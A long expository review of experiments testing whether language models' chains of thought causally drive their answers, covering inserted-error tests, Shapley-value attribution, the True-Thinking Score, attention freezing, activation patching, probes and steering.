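Recovery is much less reliable when the inserted text is longer. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started reasoning models' thinking with one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or an attempt at the right question that reached a wrong answer. The DeepSeek-distilled models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, did worse with all four, losing 92% of their original accuracy in the most extreme case.

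The models could usually tell that reasoning was irrelevant when asked to judge it, but they tended to continue the same reasoning when it appeared in their own thinking. Larger models were more likely to do this if the passage was short, and the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most with wrong solutions and altered questions, but accuracy in those cases still reached at most about half its normal level.

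Yang and colleagues also read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant passage. In 29 of them, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but only to check details of the irrelevant problem. Expressions of doubt are therefore a poor sign of recovery unless we know what the model is doubting.

Li and Goyal distracted models by inserting the first fifth of the model's reasoning about another question. They tested 15 open models on math problems that all of them normally solved every time, and average accuracy fell to 75%. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them on standard math benchmarks, recovered only 33% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98% of the time. Von Recum and colleagues found a higher recovery rate, probably largely because their unrelated opening was a single sentence.

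### Errors in a solution handed to the model

Yang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because editing a model's thinking requires access to it, which the developers did not provide. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, avoided this problem by putting a partial solution in the prompt and asking the model to complete it. They tested 13 models on GSM8K with five kinds of corruption. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an uncorrupted partial solution.

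| Corruption | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | −18 | −58 | −35 | −7 | +1 |
| Changed units | −9 | −33 | −7 | −8 | −2 |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | −3 | −7 | −17 | 0 | +1 |
| Missing steps | −2 | −15 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Larger models lost less mainly when the error was wrong arithmetic, with losses about 17 points smaller for each tenfold increase in parameters. The difference was 3 to 4 points for changed units, false claims and missing steps, and almost zero for irrelevant additions. These estimates are rough because the sizes of the closed models are guesses. The paper's abstract reports that even the largest models lost 20–30% when units were changed, but its results show losses of 1 to 8 points for all the large models except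 GPT-4o-mini, which lost 20. Some of those losses may not be errors in reasoning, since a change from minutes to seconds is mathematically valid and many of the questions don't specify a unit.

In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 61% of the questions correctly after an arithmetic error was inserted. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, a DeepSeek-distilled model of the same size and from the same Llama family reached the correct answer after 96% of wrong steps, on harder problems. Training for long reasoning may explain part of this gap, but the experiments differ in other ways too. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the result of a calculation, so the correct value might appear nowhere in the text, whereas von Recum and colleagues left the earlier correct steps in place. A model may also be less likely to correct an error in a solution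 that a user asks it to complete than one in its own reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* includes both ordinary and reasoning models but doesn't isolate the effect of training.

A model can respond to an error without naming it, as Mistral Large did in one pair of completions. Given a correct partial solution, it finished the problem. When the same solution contained "40 − 7 = 89", it first proposed to review the solution and correct any mistakes, then wrote 33 without mentioning the 89. The error clearly changed the model's behaviour, even though the answer was the same.

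The experiments that edited a model's own thinking to study recovery mostly used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. *Fragile Thoughts* tests stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only on errors placed in the prompt. Developers have since released more capable models, and there appear to be no published tests of either kind on the current flagships.

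## Several routes to the same answer

A model can survive an inserted error without correcting it if the right value appears somewhere else in the text. Suppose a model solves the pens problem by writing these two lines and then answering 54:

- 12 × 7 = 84
- Check: 10 × 7 + 2 × 7 = 84

Suppose also that the model can take the 84 from either line but has no other way to get it. If an experimenter corrupts either line and leaves the other alone, the answer is still 54. Someone who corrupts one step at a time would conclude that neither line affects the answer, yet corrupting both changes it.

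### Dividing the credit between steps

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a way to divide the credit for a joint result. Start with every step corrupted, then restore the steps one by one in a random order. The Shapley value of a step is how much its restoration improves the result, averaged over all possible orders. If v(T) is the result when only the steps in the set T are intact, and there are n steps, the Shapley value of step i is

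φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of steps that excludes step i. |T| is the number of steps in T, and the first bracket is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the steps in T come before i.

In the example, let v be 1 if the answer is 54 and 0 otherwise. Restoring either line first raises v from 0 to 1, and restoring the other then adds nothing. Each line comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½.

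Two lines would also get ½ each if the model needed both, because the answer would become right only once both were restored. The Shapley value therefore shows that a step contributed, but not whether it was redundant. To tell whether it was, we also need the single edits, which change the answer if the model needs both lines but not if the lines are redundant.

Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, applied the idea to language models. Gao first ran an ordinary inserted-error test on GSM8K, changing one number in a correct chain by at most 3 and having the model rewrite the rest. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 33% of the time. GPT-4 also recovered 65% of the time on problems it got wrong without written reasoning, so most of its recoveries did not come from answering the question immediately.

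Gao then tried to trace which earlier numbers each new number in a chain depended on. If a model in effect takes a vote among several copies of the same value, changing one copy hardly affects the outcome. Gao therefore blanked out different combinations of numbers and used the probabilities of later numbers to calculate Shapley values. If the model takes a vote among three copies, each gets a third of the credit.

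In the one passage Gao measured, credit was more spread out in more capable models. The spread was equivalent to an even split among about 2.2 numbers for an early GPT-3 model, 2.6 for GPT-3.5 and 3.1 for GPT-4. This might reflect more redundancy, but credit can also be spread out because a step needs several numbers together, as 23 − 20 = 3 needs both 23 and 20.

The orders in the Shapley formula are the orders in which steps are restored, and the model always reads the steps in their original sequence. This answers a reader of Gao's post who objected that Shapley values assume the participants can join in any order, while the order of a text matters. Some combinations of steps, such as a correct last step after a series of wrong ones, pose a more serious problem because they produce text that the model would hardly ever write itself. Another reader pointed out that copying a number takes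 very little computation, so recovering from a miscopied number is weak evidence of whether the model relies on its text for calculations.

The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because a chain with 20 numbers has over a million combinations to test. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues) reduced the computation by sampling combinations when calculating Shapley values for the mathematical expressions in worked examples. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues) uses a different causal model of the chain, for which the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

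### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, need only four measurements per step, because they treat all the earlier steps as a single block. They cut the chain off right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and read off the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full chain. Call that answer y\*, the question q, the step s and the earlier steps C. The corrupted versions, s′ and C′, have each number changed by 1, 2 or 3. (If the tested step contains no numbers, the experimenters delete it instead.) Then

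necessity = P(y\* | q, C, s) − P(y\* | q, C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y\* | q, C′, s) − P(y\* | q, C′, s′)

True-Thinking Score = ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| ) / 2

Necessity is the effect of corrupting the step when everything before it is intact, which is roughly what the ordinary test measures. Sufficiency is the effect of the same edit when the earlier steps are wrong too. The score uses absolute values because the model has used a step even if that step misleads it and makes y\* less likely.

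Take the check in the pens example, with invented probabilities.

| Earlier line | Check | Probability of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.95 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.95 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.10 |

The check's necessity is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, so the ordinary test would class it as decorative. But its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.4.

This measure is closely related to the Shapley value. If the calculation includes only the step and the block of earlier steps, the step's Shapley value is the average of its effects with the block intact and with the block corrupted, which is also 0.4 here. The two measures differ only when an effect is negative. A fully redundant step can therefore score at most 0.5.

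Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative, so the two effects of such a step add up to at most one percentage point. When eight recent open models worked on MATH problems, many of their steps met this criterion, including nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for the roughly trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these decorative steps were calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of the steps written by a DeepSeek-distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored above 0.3.

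The experimenters also deleted steps and had the model answer from the rest. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when the highest-scoring steps were deleted first. They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 chains shortened this way. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average chain shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of one third, which they incorrectly describe as 66%.

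Deleting many steps together is a better test for redundancy than deleting one. If two low-scoring steps were each other's only backup, removing both would change the answer. But the model may still be able to reach the answer from the remaining steps or the question. As Zhao and colleagues themselves say of other pruning methods, the fact that a chain works without a step doesn't show that the step had no causal role when it was there.

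The same caution applies to *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its method replaces a step, has a model write new continuations, and drops the step if most of them are sound, so any step that the model can reliably repair or work around counts as unnecessary. On GSM8K, one version cut chains from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0 while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%.

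### What a low score can hide

The True-Thinking Score detects redundancy between steps but not between a step and the question, because the experimenters never alter the question. If a model can work out the answer from either the step or the question, corrupting the step has no effect, whether the earlier steps are right or wrong. Both terms of the score are then zero, as they would be for a decorative step.

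Silent correction can also produce a zero. The model has to answer immediately, so it can't write out a correction, but it might still recompute 12 × 7 internally when it reads a wrong product. Errors of at most 3 leave the wording and the order of operations intact, which makes silent correction easier.

Another problem is that the model answers right after the tested step, before any later steps are in the text. An early step in a long chain may therefore score close to zero because the model can't work out the answer yet, even if later steps depend on that step completely. This could partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

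One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to remove every other source of the answer. The task is to simplify a trigonometric expression. The earlier steps arrive at the answer, cot x, and the tested step checks it. Corrupting the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were also corrupted. But the experimenters corrupted earlier steps only by changing numbers, and "cot x" doesn't contain any, so the answer was presumably still in the corrupted steps.

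A high score can also mislead, because a model might use a step only when the steps before it are full of errors. Zhao and colleagues describe their score as a probe that may miss some causal pathways.

### Changing the question

An experimenter can test whether the question is the other route by changing the question and keeping the chain. If the question now has 8 pens per box but the chain still gives a total of 84, a model that follows the chain answers 54, while one that works from the question answers 12 × 8 − 30 = 66.

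*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, writes a short chain of thought, and then outputs movements. In ten tasks set in the same scene, the researchers swapped object names in the instruction, the chain of thought, or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They then counted how often the robot completed the original task.

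| Instruction | Chain of thought | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |

The second row is an ordinary inserted-error test, in which corrupting the chain lowers success by 20.8 percentage points. That result suggests the chain has a modest influence. But when the instruction is wrong, a correct chain raises success by 47.8 points on average, with gains of 10 to 87 points across all ten tasks. The ordinary test therefore missed much of the chain's influence because the instruction was correct.

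We can also estimate how often either text was enough. Every condition used the same starting positions. The robot succeeded from 76.5% of them with only the instruction correct and from 59.3% with only the chain correct, so it must have succeeded in both conditions from at least 35.8%. It succeeded from at most 11.5% with both texts wrong. So from at least 24% of positions, the robot succeeded when either text alone was correct but failed when both were wrong. We would expect this pattern from redundant routes, although the robot might normally rely on one text and use the other only when the two conflict.

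The correct chain only partly restored success, leaving it 38 points below normal, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5–15 points. Some of this gap may come from the conflict between the wrong instruction and the correct chain, or from the way the experimenters inserted the chain, which duplicated the markers around it. They did not test an empty chain, so we can't separate the benefit of supplying a correct chain from the benefit of removing a wrong one. Most of the swapped-in objects were also not in the scene, so the wrong instruction often named an impossible goal, which may have made it easier for the chain to override.

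Whether the chain or the instruction prevails also depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that mismatched the two, in which a robot model called GraspVLA carried out the chain's task 94% of the time and never carried out the instruction's.

### Restricting what the answer can draw on

Instead of changing the question, researchers can prevent the model from using it when it answers. A language model processes each token partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, block attention from the answer to the prompt, or from the answer to the chain, and measure how much the answer's probabilities change. With P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, the two measures are

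direct effect = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

A large direct effect means the answer drew on something in the prompt that did not come through the chain. High necessity means the answer needed the chain. If both are close to zero, either source is enough, as with redundant routes. But a model that normally answers from the question and uses the chain only when the question is blocked would give the same result.

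The block is also incomplete. The model processed the chain while it could still see the prompt, so its internal values for the chain's tokens may contain information from the question that was never written out. A model could work out 54 early and carry it forward in those values. A model that has never had to answer with part of its input blocked may also behave abnormally.

The necessity measure performed poorly in practice. The researchers compared two models on science questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89% of these cases and a DeepSeek-distilled model in 54%, so they expected Qwen to score higher on necessity, but it scored lower. They attribute this to a bias in the measure. Redundancy could also explain the result, because the hint states an answer, and a model that normally uses its chain of thought could still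 take that answer from the prompt. The comparison is also an imperfect check, because acknowledging a hint isn't the same as depending on the chain.

Jia and colleagues found that the direct-effect measure was also unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer. They prefer to calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token's internal values and compare the totals for the prompt and the chain. This method ranked the two models in the expected order. But it measures small changes around the original text, so it can miss a backup source that matters only when the main one fails.

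They also modified training to weaken the direct route. In one experiment, they trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. They then changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the chain to see which copy affected the answer more. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the answer depended more on the copy in the prompt. With three of the four modified training methods, the copy in the chain mattered about as much or more. One of these methods also made answers considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong. But a model trained with the same method on problems without hints still followed wrong hints in later tests about as often as after ordinary training, though it was more likely to mention them. Making answers depend more on the chain therefore doesn't always make the reasoning more robust.

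### Making the model forget a step

Even if the text and the question no longer supply a fact, the model may have stored it during training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to close this route by changing the model's parameters. They take one step from a chain the model wrote and train the model to make that step's content words less likely. They update only the part of each layer that earlier research had identified as a store of facts. Then they ask the question again, this time requiring an answer with no written reasoning. If unlearning at least one step changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful.

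Tests for side effects covered 20 other questions from the same dataset and general accuracy on MMLU. In every combination of model and dataset, at least 94.8% of the model's answers to the other questions stayed the same on average, and MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. The forgetting was partial, reducing the probability of the targeted step by 19% to 72%, depending on the model and dataset.

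The researchers ran an inserted-error test on the same questions for comparison. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, forgetting changed the answer for more chains than inserted errors did. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ARC (Challenge), forgetting changed the answer for 40% of chains and inserted errors for 16%. In the clearest exception, a Phi-3 model on StrategyQA, forgetting changed 22% and inserted errors 50%, but forgetting was also weakest there. The comparison may favour forgetting, because a chain counts as faithful if any one of its steps has an effect, while the inserted-error test is described as altering a single step.

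The two tests measure different things, however. Tutek and colleagues include only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain, a restriction that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also notes when applying their method. The model writes nothing before its new answer, so the experiment shows that the model uses the knowledge in that step when it answers directly, but can't show that the written step caused the original answer. A chain can pass this test even if none of its written steps affected the answer, as long as it accurately describes what the model did internally.

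The correlation between stronger forgetting and more changed answers was 0.94. Tutek and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger forgetting might also do more damage to related knowledge, which 20 other questions may not reveal. The method would also be difficult to use on the pens problem, because arithmetic is harder to erase than facts.

### Backups inside the network

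Researchers studying the internals of language models have found both backups that are normally inactive and routes that run in parallel. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early model, finishes a sentence by naming the right person. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the missing last word is "Mary". The researchers traced this behavior mostly to 26 attention heads, which are units that move information between tokens. Some of these, called name mover heads, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers disabled them, other heads that had not been doing this job took over, which makes this a case of preemption, like silent correction.

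McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers when models recalled facts. After the researchers disabled one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. This compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

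Such backups make it plausible that a model could compensate for a bad step without writing anything. They are not direct evidence that it does, because disabling a component damages the network, while an inserted error only adds misleading text to its input.

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked for parallel routes in Llama-2 7B as it used a chain of thought to solve puzzles about invented creatures. One puzzle states that all tumpuses are bright, every lempus is a tumpus and Max is a lempus, then asks whether Max is bright. To avoid activating backups, they traced the routes without switching any of them off. At each stage of the chain, several attention heads in the second half of the network contributed the next word. Tracing back from these heads, they found some heads that collected the word from the question and others that collected it from the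 chain so far. The chain mattered more as a source when the model had to combine two statements into a new one than when it only had to copy a statement.

Jia and Mu summarize this result as models solving problems through shortcuts while also following the written steps, and a survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), describes it in much the same way. Both descriptions go somewhat beyond what the experiment showed. A head that finds "tumpus" in the question has located one word of the next step, which is much less than solving the whole puzzle. The results show that the model draws on the question and the chain at the same time, which is necessary for redundant routes but doesn't establish them, because the researchers didn't show that either source would have been enough alone.

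## What happens inside the model after the error

A model that uses both the question and its written steps might rely less on a step that looks wrong. If so, the inserted-error test would underestimate how much the model normally uses its reasoning. Researchers can check for this shift by measuring and altering the model's internal values around the error.

### Layers, attention and patching

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Attention weights set how much information the update draws from each earlier token. After writing "84 − 30 =", for example, the model might use attention to fetch the 84 and the 30 and then subtract them in later layers.

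Activation patching copies some of these internal values from one run into another. If researchers copy in the values at the first number from a run in which it was 94, and the model now writes 64, those values determined the result. Editing the text changes the number before the first layer, so every layer processes the change. Patching can introduce the change at any later layer, which lets researchers find out at which layers it affects the result.

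### Editing one number in a sum

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, used both methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The team, at Brown University, had it add two three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model might manage it without written steps, which leaves open whether it uses them. They wrote 256 chains of thought in one fixed format, modelled on the chains that GPT-OSS-20B usually writes. For 111 + 435, the chain first rewrites the sum as 111 + 400 + 30 + 5 and then adds the parts one at a time:

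- First addition: 111 + 400 = 511
- Middle addition: 511 + 30 = 541
- Last addition: 541 + 5 = 546

It then repeats the total in a sentence that begins "So the sum is".

In the first experiment, the researchers changed one number and looked only at the next result. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that follows the text writes 641. The model wrote the number implied by the edit 39.3% of the time on average across five kinds of step, and 21.1% of the time for the middle addition, the step shown in this example.

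One of the five steps only required the model to copy the total into "So the sum is". When the experimenters changed the total, the model copied the wrong one about half the time and otherwise wrote the original, 546. Kang and colleagues conclude that when the model wrote 546, it had already determined the answer independently of the chain. But the text still contained "541 + 5", so the model could have added those numbers to get 546.

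Further edits to the middle addition show how much the two copies of 511 support each other.

| Number changed | Model writes 641 |
|---|---|
| The 511 that ends "111 + 400 = 511" | 9.4% |
| The 511 in "511 + 30" | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The text looks fairly unimportant when only one copy is changed, but changing both copies completely determines the result. The model's reply to the user follows the same pattern. The chain states the total twice near the end. Changing only the last copy never changed the reply, so a test that edits one step at a time would class the last total as decorative, but changing both copies changed the reply 99.2% of the time.

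Kang and colleagues think that when the copies of 511 disagree, the model mostly works out the intermediate result from the two numbers in the question. But their data suggest that much of the support for that result comes from the chain. The model followed the change 21.1% of the time when they changed only the 511 in "511 + 30", and 58.8% of the time when they also changed the earlier expressions "111 + 400".

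### What the model writes when it can continue

The experimenters next edited each of the 256 chains at 12 positions and let the model write freely after each edit, which gave 3,072 continuations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of these, and two people also labelled 60 of them.

| Response | Example | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: the model points out the error and fixes it | It questions "112 + 100 = 812" and writes 212 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
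| Follow-through: it carries the error to a wrong answer | 352 + 70 = 822, so the sum is 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: it adds a step that makes up for the error | 252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: it carries the error through the sums, then states the right answer | The sums reach 601, but it gives 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The shares are approximate. The 60 continuations came from only five addition problems, and the experimenters adjusted Claude's instructions until it agreed with the people on 57 of those same 60.

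Kang and colleagues interpret corrections and follow-throughs as signs that the model reasons with its chain, and the other two responses as signs that it is justifying an answer it already has. They add that a correction could also be a justification, if the model rejects a number because it doesn't lead to that answer.

The recoveries show more than this division suggests. In the example, the chain would normally have split 175 into 100, 70 and 5. The edit replaced the 100 with 500, and the model then subtracted 325, which leaves 175. The model must have taken the 500 into account to choose 325, so this is a silent correction, in which the model compensates for an error without mentioning it. An override shows less, because the text doesn't show where the right answer came from.

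### When the edit stops working

To find out how the model processes an edited number, Kang and colleagues patched the middle addition one layer at a time, using values from a run on a different sum. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model write the result that the new number implied, while patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place.

The experimenters suggest that the early layers check whether a number fits its surroundings. A 611 that enters as text fails this check. A 611 patched in at layer 5 or later comes from a run where it did fit, so it carries no sign of a problem. After layer 19, the patch comes too late to affect the result. The experimenters also patched all layers up to a given one and saw a very similar pattern, which they take to mean that the sign of a problem is in the internal values at the edited number itself.

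Another possible explanation is that the patched values contain more than the number, because attention has mixed in information from the rest of the text by the middle layers. They might include information about the other sum's later results. A patch could then support 641 more strongly than a text edit does, even if the model never checks anything.

### Freezing attention

The most direct evidence comes from the attention weights. Kang and colleagues recorded the weights from 20 other addition problems, with and without an edit, and imposed them on the 256 edited runs, so the model could no longer shift its attention in response to the error. These are the results for the middle addition.

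| Attention weights | Model follows the error |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Taken from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Taken from other edited runs | 14.7% |

Kang and colleagues infer that the model may normally get 541 by reading the 511 and adding 30, but uses other sources when the number looks wrong. The edited run then shows little dependence on a number that the ordinary run used, because inserting the error changes the process the test is meant to measure.

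The equations for the three explanations of an unchanged answer show how large the distortion could be. Ignoring redundant routes, the model follows an error at a rate of c(1 − k), where c is the share of cases in which it uses the step and k is the chance that it catches the error. If freezing attention does nothing except switch off the check, then

c = 0.733

0.733 × (1 − k) = 0.211, so k ≈ 0.71

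A test result of 21% would then come from a model that uses the step 73% of the time and catches 71% of errors.

This model probably falls somewhere between silent correction and redundant routes. The probabilities it assigned to possible next numbers showed that processes favouring the original result and processes favouring the altered one were often active at the same time. The edit may therefore change the balance between processes that are already running.

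### Does freezing attention reveal reliance or force it?

The attention weights from unedited runs show where the model usually reads from, so the 73.3% is good evidence that information normally flows from the written number to the next result, but weaker evidence that the model needs that number. In an ordinary run, both copies of 511 and the question all support 541, so it makes no difference which one the model uses. Freezing attention creates a conflict between these sources and also prevents the model from responding to it as it usually would. The next result then follows the written number most of the time, but the model might still have reached 541 without it.

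The runs with attention from other edited problems control for the possibility that imposing weights from any different problem disrupts the model so badly that it follows whatever text it is given. The model rarely followed the error in these runs, so general disruption can't explain the 73.3%, and the pattern of attention itself must matter.

The control worked less well for two of the other steps. On the first addition, it often made the model write numbers that matched neither the original result nor the altered one. When the model had to copy the total, it followed the error less often with either set of frozen weights than with its attention free. Kang and colleagues suspect that the method damages the model's usual processes, and that the original total survives because more of those processes support it.

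They also tried to remove the model's doubt directly through steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the model's internal values or subtracting it from them. Other researchers had found a direction that makes models backtrack more in their reasoning. Subtracting this "doubt" direction raised the rate of following from 21.1% to 56.6%, while random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the edited numbers themselves hardly moved the model's values along the doubt direction, so subtracting it may have made the model more trusting in general, which would be a case of forcing reliance. Kang and colleagues call these results inconclusive about how the model marks an edited number.

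### How far one addition step generalizes

The effect was strongest for the middle addition. A few other steps showed it, mostly less clearly. GPT-OSS-20B with two other prompts, and a DeepSeek-distilled model with 8 billion parameters, followed the edits to most steps either nearly always or nearly never. The distilled model followed them considerably more often than GPT-OSS-20B did. The pattern across layers reappeared in GPT-OSS-20B with one of the other prompts, at a step where the model copies the total.

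The edit was also unusually easy to detect, because it put a 611 right after a 511 that it should have matched. When both copies were 611, the model always wrote 641, even though "111 + 400 = 611" is wrong. The fixed format left it no room to point out the error before writing the next number. GPT-4 likewise recovered less often in Yee and colleagues' experiment when the error appeared twice. The loss of reliance may therefore depend on a visible conflict in the text, which many inserted errors don't create.

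Kang and colleagues expect the effect to occur on harder tasks too, since each step of a hard task can be easy, but they tested only addition. Their results show that an edit *can* change how much a model relies on a step. How often this happens in other inserted-error tests is unknown.

### Predicting how a model will respond

If a model responds internally to an error, its internal values might indicate what it will do next. Researchers can test this with a probe, a small program trained to predict something from those values. Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's internal values at tokens before, at and after the edit. The probes predicted whether the continuation would be a silent bypass, a self-correction or error propagation.

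The best probe for distinguishing all three types was 75.3% accurate, and one that only distinguished silent bypass from the other two was 79.4% accurate. Always guessing silent bypass, the most common type, would have been about 67% accurate. A third probe detected error propagation with 86.2% accuracy, but always answering "no" would have been at least 67% accurate.

Much of this accuracy depends on the labels. Three-way probes scored 99.9% with labels from keyword rules and 75.0% with labels from the judge model. The keyword labels partly reflected the type of edit, which the probe could easily detect. The bypass probe matched 66.7% of 198 labels from a human annotator, while always guessing bypass would have matched 60.6%. The probe beat that guess by 21 points on MMLU, tied with it on GSM8K and did 6 points worse on BIG-Bench Hard.

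A probe could also score well by identifying the task. Nearly all GSM8K continuations were silent bypasses, so detecting that a question was a math word problem would be enough. The MMLU result suggests that the probe detected more than this, but the sample was small.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would not explain an unchanged answer, because the silent bypass label covers all three explanations.

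### Steering a model towards or away from a step

A probe shows that internal values contain information, but the model may not use it. Jia and Mu tested this by steering Gemma along the direction their probe used to detect error propagation. They tried 11 strengths on 66 continuations that had bypassed the error and 66 that had propagated it. The first group still never gave a wrong answer, and the second still gave one at least 88% of the time. Steering along random directions worked no better or worse.

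Jia and Mu then steered along up to eight directions at once. At the strongest setting, this changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation (24.6%), but never in more than 8.3% of silent bypasses. They conclude that they could detect the type of response but not reliably control it.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a direction they computed as the average difference in internal values between steps that scored at least 0.9 on their True-Thinking Score and steps that scored 0. They added this direction to the model's internal values at the tokens of an edited step, or subtracted it, and had the model answer immediately.

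The engagement test used cases where the model had answered correctly despite the error. The experimenters added the direction to make the model use the bad step, then counted how often its answer became wrong. The disengagement test used cases where the error had misled the model. Here they subtracted the direction and counted how often the answer became right. The table averages the results over three sets of math problems.

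| Model | Engagement | Random direction | Disengagement | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 53% | 3% | 60% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 23% | 4% | 46% | 33% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 45% | 11% | 67% | 56% |

Depending on the dataset, steering toward engagement succeeded in 14.0–59.5% of cases and steering toward disengagement in 35.3–91.2%. These figures are for whichever layer worked best, so they show what steering can achieve rather than its typical effect.

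The disengagement results seem less impressive because random directions also restored the right answer in up to 76.5% of cases. The correct earlier steps were still in the text, so anything that disrupted the bad step could help. The engagement results are more specific to the direction used, since random directions seldom made a right answer wrong. But the experimenters counted any wrong answer, so in some of these cases the model may not have been following the inserted error.

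Steering towards a step increased attention to it by 193% on average, and steering away reduced attention by 32.3%. This fits the finding that GPT-OSS-20B follows errors more when its attention can't shift away from them. However, changing attention directly at a single layer had a smaller effect than steering in 17 of 18 comparisons, so attention to the step is probably only part of the mechanism.

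Zhao and colleagues also steered models towards correct checks that the models had written but not used. Errors in earlier steps had misled the models despite these checks. Steering recovered the right answer at most about 51% of the time. A step can therefore contain usable information and still have no effect unless the model is steered to use it.

Several differences might explain why one team succeeded where the other mostly failed:

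- **What the direction represents.** Zhao and colleagues built theirs from steps whose effect on the answer they had measured. Jia and Mu used labels of the model's behaviour, which were noisy and varied with the task.
- **Where it goes.** Zhao and colleagues changed the values of the step itself, which later tokens read. Jia and Mu applied their direction while the model generated its continuation.
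- **How strong it is.** Jia and Mu used a direction of length 1, multiplied by at most 10. In GPT-OSS-20B, the internal values at a token typically have a length in the hundreds or thousands. If Gemma's are similar, the push was tiny.
- **What happens next.** A model that must answer immediately can't undo the effect of steering, but one that continues its reasoning can.

No experiment has varied these factors separately, but the comparison shows that the failure of one steering method is weak evidence that a model's response to errors is fixed.

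### Comparing answers with and without reasoning

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the text unedited and tested whether the model uses the same internal concepts when it answers directly as when it reasons first. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal values down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They compared the features active just before a direct answer with those active just before an answer that followed a chain of thought, using only questions on which the two answers agreed.

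In five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, 33–75% of the features behind the direct answer were also active after the chain. The experimenters removed these shared features from the direct run and measured

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

On ARC (Easy), the average drop ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, depending on the model. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, so the drop was mostly due to the shared features. The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the drop. Cases with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than cases in general to show an above-median drop.

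On GSM8K, the average drop was only 0.04 to 0.17. Direct answers to these word problems may depend less on the concepts that written reasoning activates. But the drop can't exceed the answer's original probability, so it may be small because the models gave their direct answers a lower probability to begin with.

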